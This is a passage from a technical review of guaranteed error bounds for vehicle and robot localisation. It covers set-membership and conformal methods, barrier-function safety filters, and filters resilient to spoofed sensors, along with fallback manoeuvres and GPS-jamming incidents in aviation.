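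In one dimension, suppose the map places a landmark at 20 metres, give or take 0.2, and the robot measures it 5 metres ahead, give or take 0.1. The robot must be between 14.7 and 15.3 metres. If it then measures a new landmark 3 metres ahead, give or take 0.1, that landmark must be between 17.6 and 18.4 metres. In three dimensions, rotation makes the exact regions too complicated to compute, so the method encloses them in slightly larger polytopes. Every output region contains the true value if every input region does.

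The drawback of set-based bounds is that they grow quickly as the robot moves. After 100 movements, each known to within 1 centimetre, the robot's position is known only to within 1 metre. A Gaussian calculation that treated 1 centimetre as three standard deviations of independent noise would give a three-standard-deviation bound of 10 centimetres. The larger bound allows for 100 errors in the same direction, which a slipping wheel or a biased sensor can cause.

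In simulation, every true pose and landmark lay inside its region. Zeng and colleagues compared this with a Gaussian method that used 99 percent regions. With about 15 points per frame, the Gaussian regions were generally smaller, but by frame 20 they had missed 9 of 20 poses and 26 of 120 landmarks. With about five points per frame, the Gaussian position region had grown to 3.12 cubic metres by frame 30, compared with 1.2 for the polytope, which is still the volume of a cube more than a metre wide. The Gaussian method ignored the geometric constraints on rotation, so it was a weak baseline when points were scarce.

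The simulated measurement errors always stayed within their stated limits, so full containment confirms the geometry but does not test the calibration. To test the calibration, the team used Replica, a set of photorealistic indoor scenes, with three random camera paths for calibration and an allowed failure rate of 1 percent per point. The true path and map again lay within the estimated regions. However, the software used the true camera motion, which a robot would not have, to reject bad matches. The regions also expanded quickly without loop closures.

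The 1 percent risk applies to each match, and the system used 15 matches for each pair of frames. Adding up the risks guarantees at least an 85 percent chance that all 15 regions are correct. After seven pairs, the total risk exceeds 100 percent and the sum no longer guarantees anything, although the regions may still be correct in practice because the polytopes are larger than necessary. Guaranteeing a 99 percent chance that every region is correct over 1,000 pairs would require a risk of one in 1.5 million per match and at least 1,499,999 calibration cases.

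Loop closures shrink the regions, because a pose must then fit both old and new observations. A false loop closure can shrink them around the wrong place and exclude the true pose. Sometimes no pose fits and the region becomes empty, which at least shows that a match is wrong. The method is also slow. Mapping took 9.3 seconds in the reported timing test, and loop-closure smoothing took about 30 seconds per frame.

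### Fixed limits on measurement error

The geometric part of this method is an example of set-membership estimation, which can start from fixed error limits instead of a calibration set. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (Calafiore, 2026) applies it to a receiver that measures its distance from several transmitters at known positions. If one measured distance is 100 metres, give or take 2, the receiver must lie in a ring between 98 and 102 metres from that transmitter. The receiver must therefore be in the region where the rings from all the transmitters overlap. The exact shape of this region is awkward to compute, so the paper finds a box that is certain to enclose it.

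Calafiore simulated transmitters scattered over a square 2,000 units wide. The table shows the average half-width of the box.

| Largest distance error | Three transmitters | Ten transmitters |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 43 units | 7 units |
| 10% | 170 units | 39 units |

With ten transmitters and errors of up to 2 percent, the centre of the box was off by 4.3 units on average, so the guaranteed bound was less than twice the typical error. This is tight for a bound that allows no failures, but the simulation drew every error from within the stated limits.

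One wrong limit can remove the true position. Take three sensors that measure the same coordinate, each supposedly accurate to within 0.3 metres. The true position is 10.0 metres, and the first two sensors read 10.2 and 10.1. The result depends on the third reading:

| Third reading | Positions that fit all three | Contains the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 m | 9.9 to 10.4 m | Yes |
| 10.5 m | 10.2 to 10.4 m | No |
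| 11.0 m | None | Region is empty |

In the second row, the third sensor's error exceeds its limit by only 0.2 metres. The region excludes the true position but is narrower than with three good sensors, so the estimate appears more precise. The larger error in the last row is safer because it produces an empty region, which makes the error detectable.

When the region is empty, Calafiore's method finds the smallest total widening of the limits that makes the measurements consistent again. In the example, a widening of 0.3 metres is enough and gives a position between 10.4 and 10.5 metres. The true position lies outside this range because it would need a widening of 0.7 metres, so the method does not restore the guarantee. Calafiore suggests checking the size of the widening and repeating the measurements if it is large.

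Limits on measurement error can come from physics, a manufacturer's certificate or calibration data. They can also be set at three standard deviations of Gaussian noise, but then there is a 2.7 percent chance that at least one of ten independent measurements exceeds its limit. A certificate that a lidar is accurate to 3 centimetres does not cover a reflection from a glass façade, which can be metres off.

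### Proving a bound for a camera pose

Verification methods try to prove a pose bound that holds for all images within stated conditions. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) groups the techniques for neural networks into reachability analysis, optimisation and search. Reachability analysis follows a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to bound its output. Optimisation methods look for a violation of the claim, and search methods combine the first two to find a counterexample.

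That work certifies local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular image cannot change the estimated pose much. This helps against slightly altered images but does not show that the original estimate was right. A network that places an aircraft 20 metres too far left could have a valid certificate that the error will stay close to 20 metres.

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, bound the true pose itself, using one image of an object with known dimensions, such as a runway marking. Their method does not need a learned pose estimate:

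1. Before use, it divides all the poses under consideration into boxes.
2. For each box, it calculates every pixel that the object could cover from any pose inside it.
3. When an image arrives, it discards the boxes that could not have produced it.
4. It uses the object's corners in the image to cut away parts of the remaining boxes.

Every approximation errs towards keeping a pose rather than ruling it out, so the remaining region contains the true pose if the assumptions hold. The region contained the true pose for all 100 simulated landing images and all 138 real images of a road-vehicle sign. The real images came from an event camera, which records changes in brightness and picks out edges well.

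The regions were less precise than their volumes suggest. In the simulation, they filled an average of 0.16 to 0.64 percent of the search space, depending on the marking. For the real images, the average was 5.5 percent, or 1.2 percent after basic noise removal. But because a pose has six dimensions, a region that fills 1.2 percent of the search space still spans 48 percent of its width in each dimension, if the region shrinks equally in all six. The calculation took between 2 and 3.5 seconds per image, which is too slow for steering.

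The guarantee holds only if the object is clearly visible, nobody has tampered with it, and noise changes no more than a set number of pixels. For the real images, Ladner and colleagues set this limit at 1 percent of the pixels, based on observed noise. They measured that noise indoors, so rain or a dirty lens could exceed the limit. The bound also covers only the position relative to the object, so if road workers have moved a sign by a metre, a correct certificate still leads to a map position that is wrong by a metre.

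A trained network can answer faster if the proof is done in advance. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) derives a model of the camera from its geometry and uses it to train a pose network with a certified maximum error. The model predicts the image each pose would produce, so the certificate covers poses that were not in the training data. The certificate applies only within a chosen range of poses where the object is fully visible and the pixel noise stays within a limit. Poses that produce the same image must also be close together. A plain octagonal sign looks identical after a turn of 45 degrees, so the range has to exclude such ambiguous orientations.

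### Comparing the guarantees

None of these methods lists faults and divides a risk budget among them, as protection-level calculations do. Bruvik and colleagues point out that their bounds are therefore not directly tied to an aviation alert limit. The methods also differ in what happens when a fault was not in the calibration data.

| Method | Main assumption | Failure probability it can support | Effect of a new fault |
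|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conformal bound | New errors are exchangeable with past ones | At least 1/(L + 1) per estimate | The guarantee is lost and the bound does not change |
| Adaptive conformal bound | The same | The same, averaged over all inputs | The guarantee is lost, but the bound may widen |
| Set membership | Every measurement error is within its limit | Zero if the assumption holds | The bound holds if the error is within its limit |
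| Certified pose from a known object | The object is visible and unaltered, and noise is within its limit | Zero if the assumption holds | The bound holds if the fault meets these conditions |
| Local robustness proof | The image differs from a given one by a limited amount | Zero for a large change in the estimate | The original estimate can still be wrong |

The zeros in the table hold only if the proof's assumptions do. If rain pushes the pixel noise over its assumed limit in one image in 10,000, a certified pose can fail that often. Where physics does not impose a limit, engineers have to show from data that violations are rare, which takes about as many independent cases as a conformal bound with the same risk. For a fault nobody has recorded, a proof has a practical advantage over a statistical bound because an engineer can calculate in advance how large the fault can be before the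 guarantee fails.

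## Controllers that allow for position error

A car whose position estimate is accurate to within 2 metres can still hit a wall if its controller treats the estimate as exact. A safety filter, which is software between the ordinary controller and the motors, can account for this error. It leaves a command unchanged if the command keeps the vehicle in a chosen set of safe states, and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does.

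### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The most common way to define the safe set is a control barrier function. This is a function h of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can simply be the distance to the wall. The filter then requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and at the boundary not at all. If the condition holds at every moment, h never falls below its starting value multiplied by e^(−γt). That number is always positive, so a vehicle that starts inside the safe set stays there.

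A robot driving straight at the wall at speed v reduces h by v metres each second. With γ set to 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

v ≤ 0.5 × distance

The robot may drive at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and up to 0.5 when it is 1 metre away. If the ordinary controller commands 3 metres per second at 10 metres, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the controller commands 7, the filter lowers this to 5.

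This assumes that the robot can follow the falling speed limit. At 5 metres per second, that means braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the brakes are weaker, the designer has to choose a smaller γ or an h that includes the stopping distance.

### Adding the error bound

Suppose the estimated distance is 10 metres and the error is at most 2 metres. The true distance could be anything from 8 to 12 metres, so the filter has to enforce the condition over that whole range. The condition is strictest at 8 metres, where it limits speed to 4 metres per second instead of 5.

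*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), by Dean, Taylor and colleagues, extends this to more complicated vehicles. Their filter checks the condition at the estimated state and subtracts a buffer:

rate of change of h − (a + b × size of command) ≥ −γ × h

Both a and b are proportional to the error bound. The term a allows for changes, within that bound, in the parts of the condition that don't depend on the command. In the wall example, γ × h changes by 0.5 for every metre of distance, so with an error bound of 2 metres, a is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The effect of speed on distance is the same everywhere, so b is zero. The condition is then −v − 1 ≥ −5, which again gives a speed limit of 4 metres per second.

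The term b matters when the effect of a command depends on the vehicle's position. Moving sideways at 1 metre per second changes the direction to a post twice as fast from 5 metres away as from 10. If the distance is uncertain, so is the effect of the command, and this uncertainty grows with the size of the command. The condition is still convex, so a standard solver can find the closest permitted command.

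### When the bound is wrong or too large

If the estimate is 10 metres but the true distance is 6, the error is 4 metres, which exceeds the bound of 2. The filter allows 4 metres per second when only 3 is safe. If the error stays the same, the robot reaches the wall after 2.8 seconds, still moving at 1 metre per second. In this example, each metre of error beyond the bound adds half a metre per second to the impact speed.

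A bound that is too large can leave the controller with no command that satisfies every condition. If a second wall stood 10 metres behind the robot and the bound were raised to 12 metres, the condition for the front wall would require the robot to reverse at 1 metre per second or more, and the condition for the rear wall would require it to drive forwards at least that fast. This robot could stand still, which is safe anywhere between the walls, but an aeroplane cannot stop in flight.

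Software often handles this by letting the solver violate the condition at a high penalty. The solver then always returns a command, but the safety proof no longer applies to that command.

In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) tested both problems in simulation. They trained a network to find the distance and direction of a small round obstacle from lidar scans, then drove a model car towards larger squares, triangles and stars. Their filter's error bound for each scan is an uncertainty score multiplied by the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in the calibration data. One version bases the score on the disagreement among several networks. The other, SCOD, compares the scan with a compact summary of the training data.

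| Error margin | Obstacles | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Familiar | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| None | Unfamiliar | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| SCOD | Unfamiliar | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Several networks | Unfamiliar | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In a second simulation, a walking robot with a camera and no error margin collided in 2 percent of trials in clear conditions. When the researchers simulated fog and changed the obstacle's shape, the robot collided in 97 percent. Neither adaptive version collided in 100 foggy trials, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. The comparison did not include a filter with a fixed margin, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adapting the margin.

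Some of the bounds were also invalid, even though the collision rates were zero. With SCOD, the interval around the estimated distance contained the true distance only 21 percent of the time, and the interval for direction contained the true direction 54 percent of the time. The safety proof requires the error to be within the bound every time, so it can't explain the lack of collisions. The margin was sensitive to a few calibration cases. When Yun and Azizan kept outliers they had previously removed, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96 to 28 percent.

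### Recovering a position when some sensors are false

An attacker who controls a sensor can make it report any value, so no fixed bound covers its error. Secure state reconstruction instead assumes that at most s sensors are false, and that those sensors can report anything. It also usually assumes that the attacker knows the whole system, including the defence, but cannot switch to different sensors during the attack.

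A system such as a vehicle is observable if its measurements over a short period determine its state. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on controllers for radio networks, Fawzi and colleagues proved that software can recover the state even when s sensors give false readings, if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

The factor of two comes from comparing two states that each fit the data if up to s sensors are treated as false. The two groups of rejected sensors have at most 2s members in total, and the remaining sensors agree with both states. If those sensors determine the state, the two states must be the same.

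If the system stays observable after the removal of any s sensors, but no more, there can be several plausible states, though only finitely many. The filter then has to be safe for all of them. The table shows this for noiseless sensors that each measure the distance to the wall, at most one of which is false.

| Readings | Plausible distances | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m and 6 m | 10 m or 6 m | 3 m/s |
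| 10 m, 6 m and 6 m | 6 m | 3 m/s |
| 10 m, 10 m and 6 m | 10 m | 5 m/s |

With two sensors, the robot can drive safely without knowing where it is. With three, it knows its position as long as at most one sensor is false. If two were false in the last set of readings, the robot would drive at 5 metres per second when only 3 was safe. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* describes this guarantee as failing discontinuously. One false sensor too many can put the position anywhere, rather than just loosening the bound slightly.

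The number of sensors is less important than what they measure. Motion sensors alone cannot give an absolute position, so a car with five of them and one GNSS receiver cannot tolerate false readings from the receiver. A second receiver helps only if an attacker can't deceive both. If one false signal reaches both receivers, it counts as two attacked sensors, so s is two.

### A secure safety filter for drones

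Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, combined state reconstruction with a control barrier function and allowed for noise in the sensors that are still correct. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It lists every way of choosing the sensors that might be correct. With eight measurements and at most one false, there are eight choices.
2. For each choice, it finds the past state that fits the chosen sensors with the least noise. If the fit needs more noise than the assumed maximum, it discards the choice.
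3. It uses the past commands to calculate where the drone would be now.
4. It adds a safety condition for each remaining state, with a buffer for noise.
5. It finds the command closest to the original one that satisfies all the conditions.

The method needs a linear model, but a drone's motion is nonlinear, so the team relied on the autopilot to handle tilt and thrust and modelled only how position and velocity respond to velocity commands in a horizontal plane. The proof also assumes that a permitted command always exists, which is hard to check beforehand. If none existed, the software made the drone hover.

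In simulation, the drone had to stay in a square 12 metres wide while visiting points close to its corners. The software received two copies of each position and velocity measurement, and the researchers altered one position value. An ordinary safety filter let the drone leave the square when the altered value was constant or a fraction of the true position. Added noise and a small constant offset did not push it out. The secure filter brought the drone back and kept it inside.

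A real quadrotor in a 6-metre square gave similar results, except that a larger offset now also made it leave the square under the ordinary filter. The secure filter kept it inside, but further from one edge than necessary. The theory predicts this because a constant offset is consistent with the drone's velocity, so the software cannot determine which position is right and has to keep both inside the square. It can reject a position that stays constant while the drone moves, because that conflicts with the velocity.

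The flights are an easier test than they may seem, because the second set of measurements was an exact copy of the first except for the differences the researchers introduced. Two real receivers would also differ because of noise, reflections and delays. The assumed noise limit would have to cover these differences, which would enlarge the buffer and let more false data pass. The team also switched on the secure filter only after the attack had begun, so the flights show recovery from an attack but don't test how the filter handles the start of one.

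### The cost of checking every combination

The number of sensor combinations grows quickly with the number of sensors. With 11 sensors, of which five may be false, there are 462 combinations. With 30 sensors, of which ten may be false, there are about 30 million, and a drone would have to check them many times a second. The general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every system.

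*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by splitting the system's motion into independent components. Each sensor that can observe a component gives a value for it, and the software keeps the values that enough sensors agree on. Trying every combination of these values still takes exponential time, so the fastest version adds up the worst value of each component instead of combining the values into complete states.

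Adding the worst value for each component is safe but cautious. Suppose one component can add 1 or 3 to the required margin and another can add 2 or 5, but the only plausible pairs are 3 with 2 and 1 with 5. The largest margin needed is 6, but adding the worst values gives 8.

In tests on randomly generated systems, the exhaustive search slowed down as the researchers added sensors, and the exact method based on components slowed down exponentially as they added components. For a vehicle with a handful of position sources, exhaustive search may still be fast enough. In a simulation with five false sensors out of 11, every version kept the system within its limits, but the fastest one changed the original commands more. The researchers assumed that the correct sensors had no noise.

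### Turning vehicles and sampled measurements

A linear model describes a car poorly because the car's direction of travel depends on its heading. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to such vehicles. A digital controller also holds each command until the next measurement, so a vehicle could be safe at two consecutive measurements but unsafe between them. The paper's safety condition adds a small margin to prevent this.

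If the system stays observable after losing any 2s sensors and the model is exact, the proof guarantees safety and that a permitted command exists. If the system can lose only s sensors and stay observable, the proof guarantees safety as long as the filter always finds a command.

An inexact model loosens the guarantee. Suppose each adequate group of correct sensors gives a region of radius δ that contains the true state. With 2s sensors to spare, every region that passes the consistency check overlaps one based only on correct sensors. Two overlapping regions span at most 4δ, so every plausible state is within 4δ of the true one. If δ is 0.25 metres, this distance is at most 1 metre. These states describe the start of the data window, and the uncertainty can grow when the software projects them to the present.

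The researchers simulated a vehicle that had to stay in a band 6 metres wide. Five sensors measured its two coordinates, its heading, and its distance and direction from a fixed point. Two of the sensors gave false coordinates that described a believable path. To the remote controller, the vehicle appeared to be following its planned route while it was leaving the band. With the secure filter, the vehicle stayed inside the band.

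Any three of the five sensors determine the state, unless the vehicle stands still or keeps moving exactly parallel to a coordinate axis. One sensor alone does not, so the state can be determined without any s = 2 of the sensors but not without 2s = 4. Safety in this example therefore depended on the filter finding a command each time. The software checked consistency against a chosen threshold, and the paper reports only this one scenario, so the simulation illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

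### Conformal bounds on camera estimates

When one network produces the only estimate, the controller can take its error bound from conformal prediction, since counting false sensors doesn't help. Yun and Azizan describe work by Shuo Yang and others that uses conformal prediction this way for a measurement-robust barrier function under random sensor noise.

The most detailed safety figures come from a related task, in which a robot arm must avoid a person whose position it estimates with cameras. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) predicted the positions of 13 points on the body at ten future moments and put a conformal region around each. Before every movement, the controller checks whether the arm could touch any of these regions before it stops. If so, the controller falls back on the last movement it found safe,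 which ends in a stop.

Each region was intended to contain the true position 99.99 percent of the time, which means a miss rate of 0.01 percent. The miss rate in the test was 0.016 percent. Each prediction has 130 regions, and 1.3 percent of predictions had at least one miss. The calibration data came from one person and the test data from another, so the test provides little evidence of how the miss rate varies between people.

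A miss is dangerous only if the arm then touches the person. To estimate how often this would happen, the team placed the failed predictions at random around a recorded robot movement 265 billion times:

| Regions | Simulated contacts | Upper bound on dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 4 | One per 1.05 million hours |
| Assuming Gaussian errors | 24,722 | One per 62 hours |

Calibration made a very large difference. The conformal system narrowly met the target of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, with 99.999 percent confidence. But the result assumes the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. At ten times that exposure, the system would probably miss the target.

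A monitor also checked for unfamiliar images and movements, and reused earlier predictions when it found them. This reduced interruptions, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover the reused predictions. The monitor was also poor at finding failed predictions, as filtering out the inputs it flagged removed only two of 436. In every test on a real robot, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, but the paper does not report the number of tests.

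### When the controller changes the errors

The people in the simulation followed recorded movements and did not react to the robot. In real use, someone may reach around a stopped arm, which changes the movements the network has to predict. Estimating a vehicle's position involves the same problem, because the vehicle's speed and route affect what its sensors measure.

The wall example shows how this can invalidate a bound. Suppose motion blur causes a position error of up to 0.4 metres for each metre per second of speed. Engineers calibrate the system at 2 metres per second and find errors of up to 0.8 metres. At an estimated distance of 10 metres, a filter with this bound allows

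0.5 × (10 − 0.8) = 4.6 metres per second

At that speed, the error can reach 1.84 metres. The calibration was correct, but the controller then drove the vehicle outside the conditions in which the calibration was valid.

*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025), by Hsu and Tsukamoto, used a controller with a conformal bound on errors in a model of the vehicle's motion. The proof of such a bound is valid only if the controller is the same during calibration and use, but inserting the new bound changes the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, studied this circular dependence.

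In an extreme example, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues showed that this can reverse the guarantee. Their model had the direction of the control wrong, so a command meant to move the system away from danger moved it closer. During calibration, the commands were small and happened to be safe every time. The filter then used the measured bound to choose much larger commands in the wrong direction, and every run became unsafe.

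Recalibrating with the new controller helps, but the next update changes the controller again. Their solution adds an allowance for this change:

new bound ≥ measured error + κ × |new bound − old bound|

Here κ is the largest change in error that a change of 1 metre in the bound can cause. In the wall example, raising the bound by 1 metre lowers the speed by 0.5 metres per second and the error by 0.2 metres, so κ is 0.2. The table compares this rule with using the last measured error.

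| Round | Simple bound | Actual error | Bound with allowance | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 m | 1.84 m | 0.80 m | 1.84 m |
| 2 | 1.84 m | 1.63 m | 2.10 m | 1.58 m |
| 3 | 1.63 m | 1.67 m | 1.67 m | 1.67 m |

After the first round, the bound with the allowance always covers the error. The simple bound is too small again in round 3.

The pattern was similar in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and a coverage target of 90 percent. A bound calibrated only once covered the errors in 66.8 percent of runs, compared with 87.2 percent for simple recalibration and 99.8 percent with the allowance. All three versions avoided every obstacle, even though the first two missed the coverage target. On a simulated pendulum, even a single calibration worked well.

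Applying this method to localisation would take more work. It assumes that the controller knows the vehicle's state exactly and that only the motion model is wrong. The first round has no guarantee, so engineers need a safe place to collect the data. The κ given by the general formula grows exponentially with the length of a run, but the proof that the bound converges requires κ to be below one third. The allowance covers only changes that the controller causes, not new fog or a new attack.

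A vehicle could in principle adjust its error bound while driving, but *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) calls certifying safety margins directly from observations made during operation an open challenge. This is even harder for position because the vehicle cannot observe its true error. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) avoids needing the true error by comparing a network's successive predictions of safety, and switches to a safer controller sooner when they disagree. Its guarantee applies to the average rate of actions that the network itself rates as unsafe. A rate of 1 percent would allow 36 seconds of such actions in an hour, possibly all in a row.

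A controller can also reduce the error by moving so that its sensors collect better information. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans routes that give a drone's camera a more informative view, and keeps the whole range of possible positions away from obstacles. It succeeded in every trial with a quadrotor model, while a version that sought better views but left out the safety margins succeeded in only 29 percent. A version with margins that did not seek better views also succeeded every time, but its error bounds were larger, so it needed larger margins.

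## What to do when the position can no longer be trusted

A safety filter can only allow for a bounded error. When an alarm shows that the position is wrong, or the error bound exceeds the alert limit, the vehicle has to stop using the suspect sensor and continue with the others. It then either recovers its position or ends the trip safely.

### Removing the suspect sensor

An alarm usually shows that two sources disagree, but not which one is wrong. With three independent sources, the software can reject the one that disagrees with the other two. With only two, it needs other evidence to choose between them, or it has to drop both and dead-reckon.

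A faulty sensor's measurements can corrupt a filter's other estimates, such as inertial bias, and these errors remain after the filter drops the sensor. To remove them, the filter can store its recent states and measurements. After an alarm, it returns to a state from before the fault and repeats the calculation without the suspect sensor.

It is hard to know how far back the filter should go. In the CUSUM example, a drift of 0.10 metres per measurement raised an alarm only after 85 measurements. A filter that went back ten measurements would restart from a position already about 7.5 metres off.

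### How long a vehicle can coast

With only an inertial unit, a constant acceleration error causes a position error of

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

Solving for time shows how long a given margin lasts:

coasting time = √(2 × margin / acceleration error)

With the earlier example's acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error reaches the 0.29-metre margin on a narrow local road after 7.6 seconds and the 0.735-metre highway margin after 12.1 seconds.

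Real coasting times are often shorter, because the formula assumes that the car starts with the right position, velocity and orientation. A sideways velocity error of 5 centimetres per second cuts the time from 7.6 seconds to 4.1. Because an accelerometer also senses gravity, an error of 0.06 degrees in the estimated tilt adds a false horizontal acceleration of 0.01 metres per second squared. A corrupted bias estimate also adds a false acceleration, and an error of 0.05 metres per second squared would use up the local margin in 3.4 seconds.

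Stopping from 26.3 metres per second at the braking rate used in the LD3 tests takes 6.6 of the 12.1 seconds, which leaves 5.5 seconds to detect the fault and respond. If the estimate is already 0.5 metres off when the alarm comes, the remaining margin lasts 6.9 seconds, only 0.3 seconds longer than the stop takes.

Other sensors slow the growth of the position error. Wheel sensors measure speed, so the software integrates once instead of twice to get position. A car that isn't skidding also moves only in the direction its wheels roll, so the filter can assume almost no sideways velocity. The error then grows with distance travelled. The table compares the options for a car at 20 metres per second, with a constant error in each sensor.

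| Source of position | Assumed error | After 10 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial unit, any direction | 0.01 m/s² | 0.5 m | 18 m |
| Wheels and heading, sideways | 0.1 degrees | 0.35 m | 2.1 m |
| Wheels, along the road | 1 percent | 2 m | 12 m |
| Camera on lane lines, sideways | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |

The inertial unit tracks position along the road more accurately than the wheels for the first 40 seconds, so the two are worth combining. A camera that tracks lane lines stops the sideways error from growing, but not the error along the road. The car can correct that error with a map whenever it recognises a sign or a bend. If such landmarks are 300 metres apart, a 1 percent wheel error grows to only 3 metres between them.

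Whether slowing down helps depends on the remaining sensors. Suppose the nearest lay-by is 200 metres ahead. With inertial data alone, a car travelling at 20 metres per second arrives after 10 seconds with a position error of 0.5 metres. At 5 metres per second, it takes 40 seconds and the error is 8 metres. With wheel sensors and a view of the lane lines, the error depends mostly on distance, so driving slowly reduces accuracy only slightly and shortens the braking distance.

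### A proposal for road tunnels

Long tunnels block satellite signals for longer than a car can rely on dead reckoning. In *Beyond Dead Reckoning*, Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues (2026) propose using sensors in the tunnel to locate cars. An optical fibre along the road tracks each vehicle continuously by its vibrations but cannot identify it. Cameras at intervals identify the vehicle and its lane. A roadside computer combines these data with the last satellite position that passed its checks at the entrance, then sends the car a position, an uncertainty and an expiry time.

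The service has three modes, which depend on an error bound and the alert limit. The examples below assume a limit of 0.72 metres.

| Mode | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The bound is within the limit and all checks pass | Bound of 0.5 m |
| Degraded | The bound exceeds the limit, or the sensors can observe less than usual | Bound of 0.9 m |
| Fallback | The vehicle's identity, the timing or the bound itself is invalid | Bound of 0.5 m, but the message has expired |

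The list includes identity because a position can be accurate but belong to another car. If the system confuses two cars driving close together, both paths still look plausible.

In aviation, a position becomes unavailable when its error bound exceeds the alert limit. Under the proposal, the car can keep using the position in a degraded mode, which is safe only if the car switches to a task with a looser limit, such as driving slowly with a larger gap. The proposal suggests that the car widen its safety margins or enter a minimum-risk mode, but it doesn't set a second, looser limit.

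Saad Saoud and colleagues call their bound a "candidate conservative bound", not a validated protection level, until tests show how often it contains the true error and how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe. Their paper contains no experiments. If the bound is too small, the car would stay in nominal mode when its error exceeds the limit. They also say that hiding the satellite data in an open-road recording does not count as a tunnel test.

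### Stopping a car

A minimal-risk manoeuvre is an automatic move to the safest state a vehicle can reach, usually a standstill. UN Regulation No. 157, which set international rules for automated lane keeping in 2021, describes one for cars with a driver. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car waits at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, but after a severe failure it starts immediately. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

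The original version limited the system to 60 kilometres per hour. Waiting ten seconds and then braking from that speed for four takes 14 seconds, but the highway margin lasts only 12.1 seconds on inertial data. A car that has lost its position therefore needs another way to stay in its lane, such as a camera that can still detect the lines, or it has to start braking at once.

A driverless car that loses its position has no driver to take over. The UN adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists the main demands on manufacturers, including audited safety management, credible testing and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable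 risk. Manufacturers must also monitor the vehicles in service and fit them with a data recorder. Those records could show how often cars stop because they have lost their position, and what happens next.

Stopping in a live lane is itself a risk. A driver following at 26.3 metres per second, who reacts after one second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, needs 113 metres to stop. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, that driver would hit the stationary car. Jamming could also stop many cars on the same road at once if they all relied on GNSS.

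Pulling over is often safer, and it doesn't require an absolute position. The car needs to know where it is relative to the lane lines, whether the shoulder is free and what is coming from behind. A car that has lost only GNSS can still measure all of this, but a car whose cameras have failed in fog may not be able to. A single fallback for every fault would therefore be too cautious in some cases and too risky in others.

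### Landing without satellite guidance

An aircraft has to keep flying when it loses GPS, which is usually manageable in cruise. Finnair told ERR News, in *Finnair plane aborts landing at Tartu airport due to GPS interference*, that its aircraft combine several sources that keep their position accurate for hours without GPS. Landing allows much less error, and at some airports the only approach procedure depends on GPS. Tartu in Estonia was one of them in April 2024, when interference prevented a Finnair flight from landing. Finnair then suspended the route for a month.

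Crews are not allowed to start or continue an approach that relies on GPS during interference, according to Radio Canada International's *GPS interference prevented Finnair’s airplane from landing in Joensuu*. The interference usually lasts only a few minutes, so waiting can be enough. At Joensuu in June 2024, the interference persisted and the captain returned to Helsinki. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, says every flight has a backup airfield where it can land without GPS.

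Katola reports that the Finnair flight that broke off its approach to Kuopio during the November 2026 interference changed runway and direction and still landed on time. It didn't need a long wait or a backup airfield, but this account rests on a single news outlet. Finnair did confirm a similar case at Kirkenes in Norway on 6 April 2026, when spoofing disrupted the first landing attempt and the second succeeded, according to The Barents Observer's *Finnair Captain*. In both cases the aircraft had enough fuel and height to try again.

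A crash in New Mexico shows how a fallback can go wrong. Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance hit a mountain ridge while the US military was jamming GPS in the area, and all four people on board died. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, is based on the investigators' preliminary report. The crew told air traffic control that they had lost GPS, and the controller gave them headings to fly. They asked for an approach that uses ground-based guidance, and the controller planned to direct them to it through right turns.

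The aircraft turned left instead, towards high ground. The crew then reported that they could see their destination, about 31 nautical miles away on a moonless night, and the controller cleared them to land visually. The aircraft hit the ridge seven minutes later.

Investigators have not yet established the cause, but several backups were weak that night. Three other aircraft had reported losing GPS and needed the same controller's attention. The airport's weather broadcast was out of service, so neither instrument approach was authorised. The missing weather data may also have made it harder to set the altimeter correctly while GPS altitude was unreliable. The military had paused the jamming at the controllers' request, but the controllers said it could resume once the crew had switched to a visual approach.

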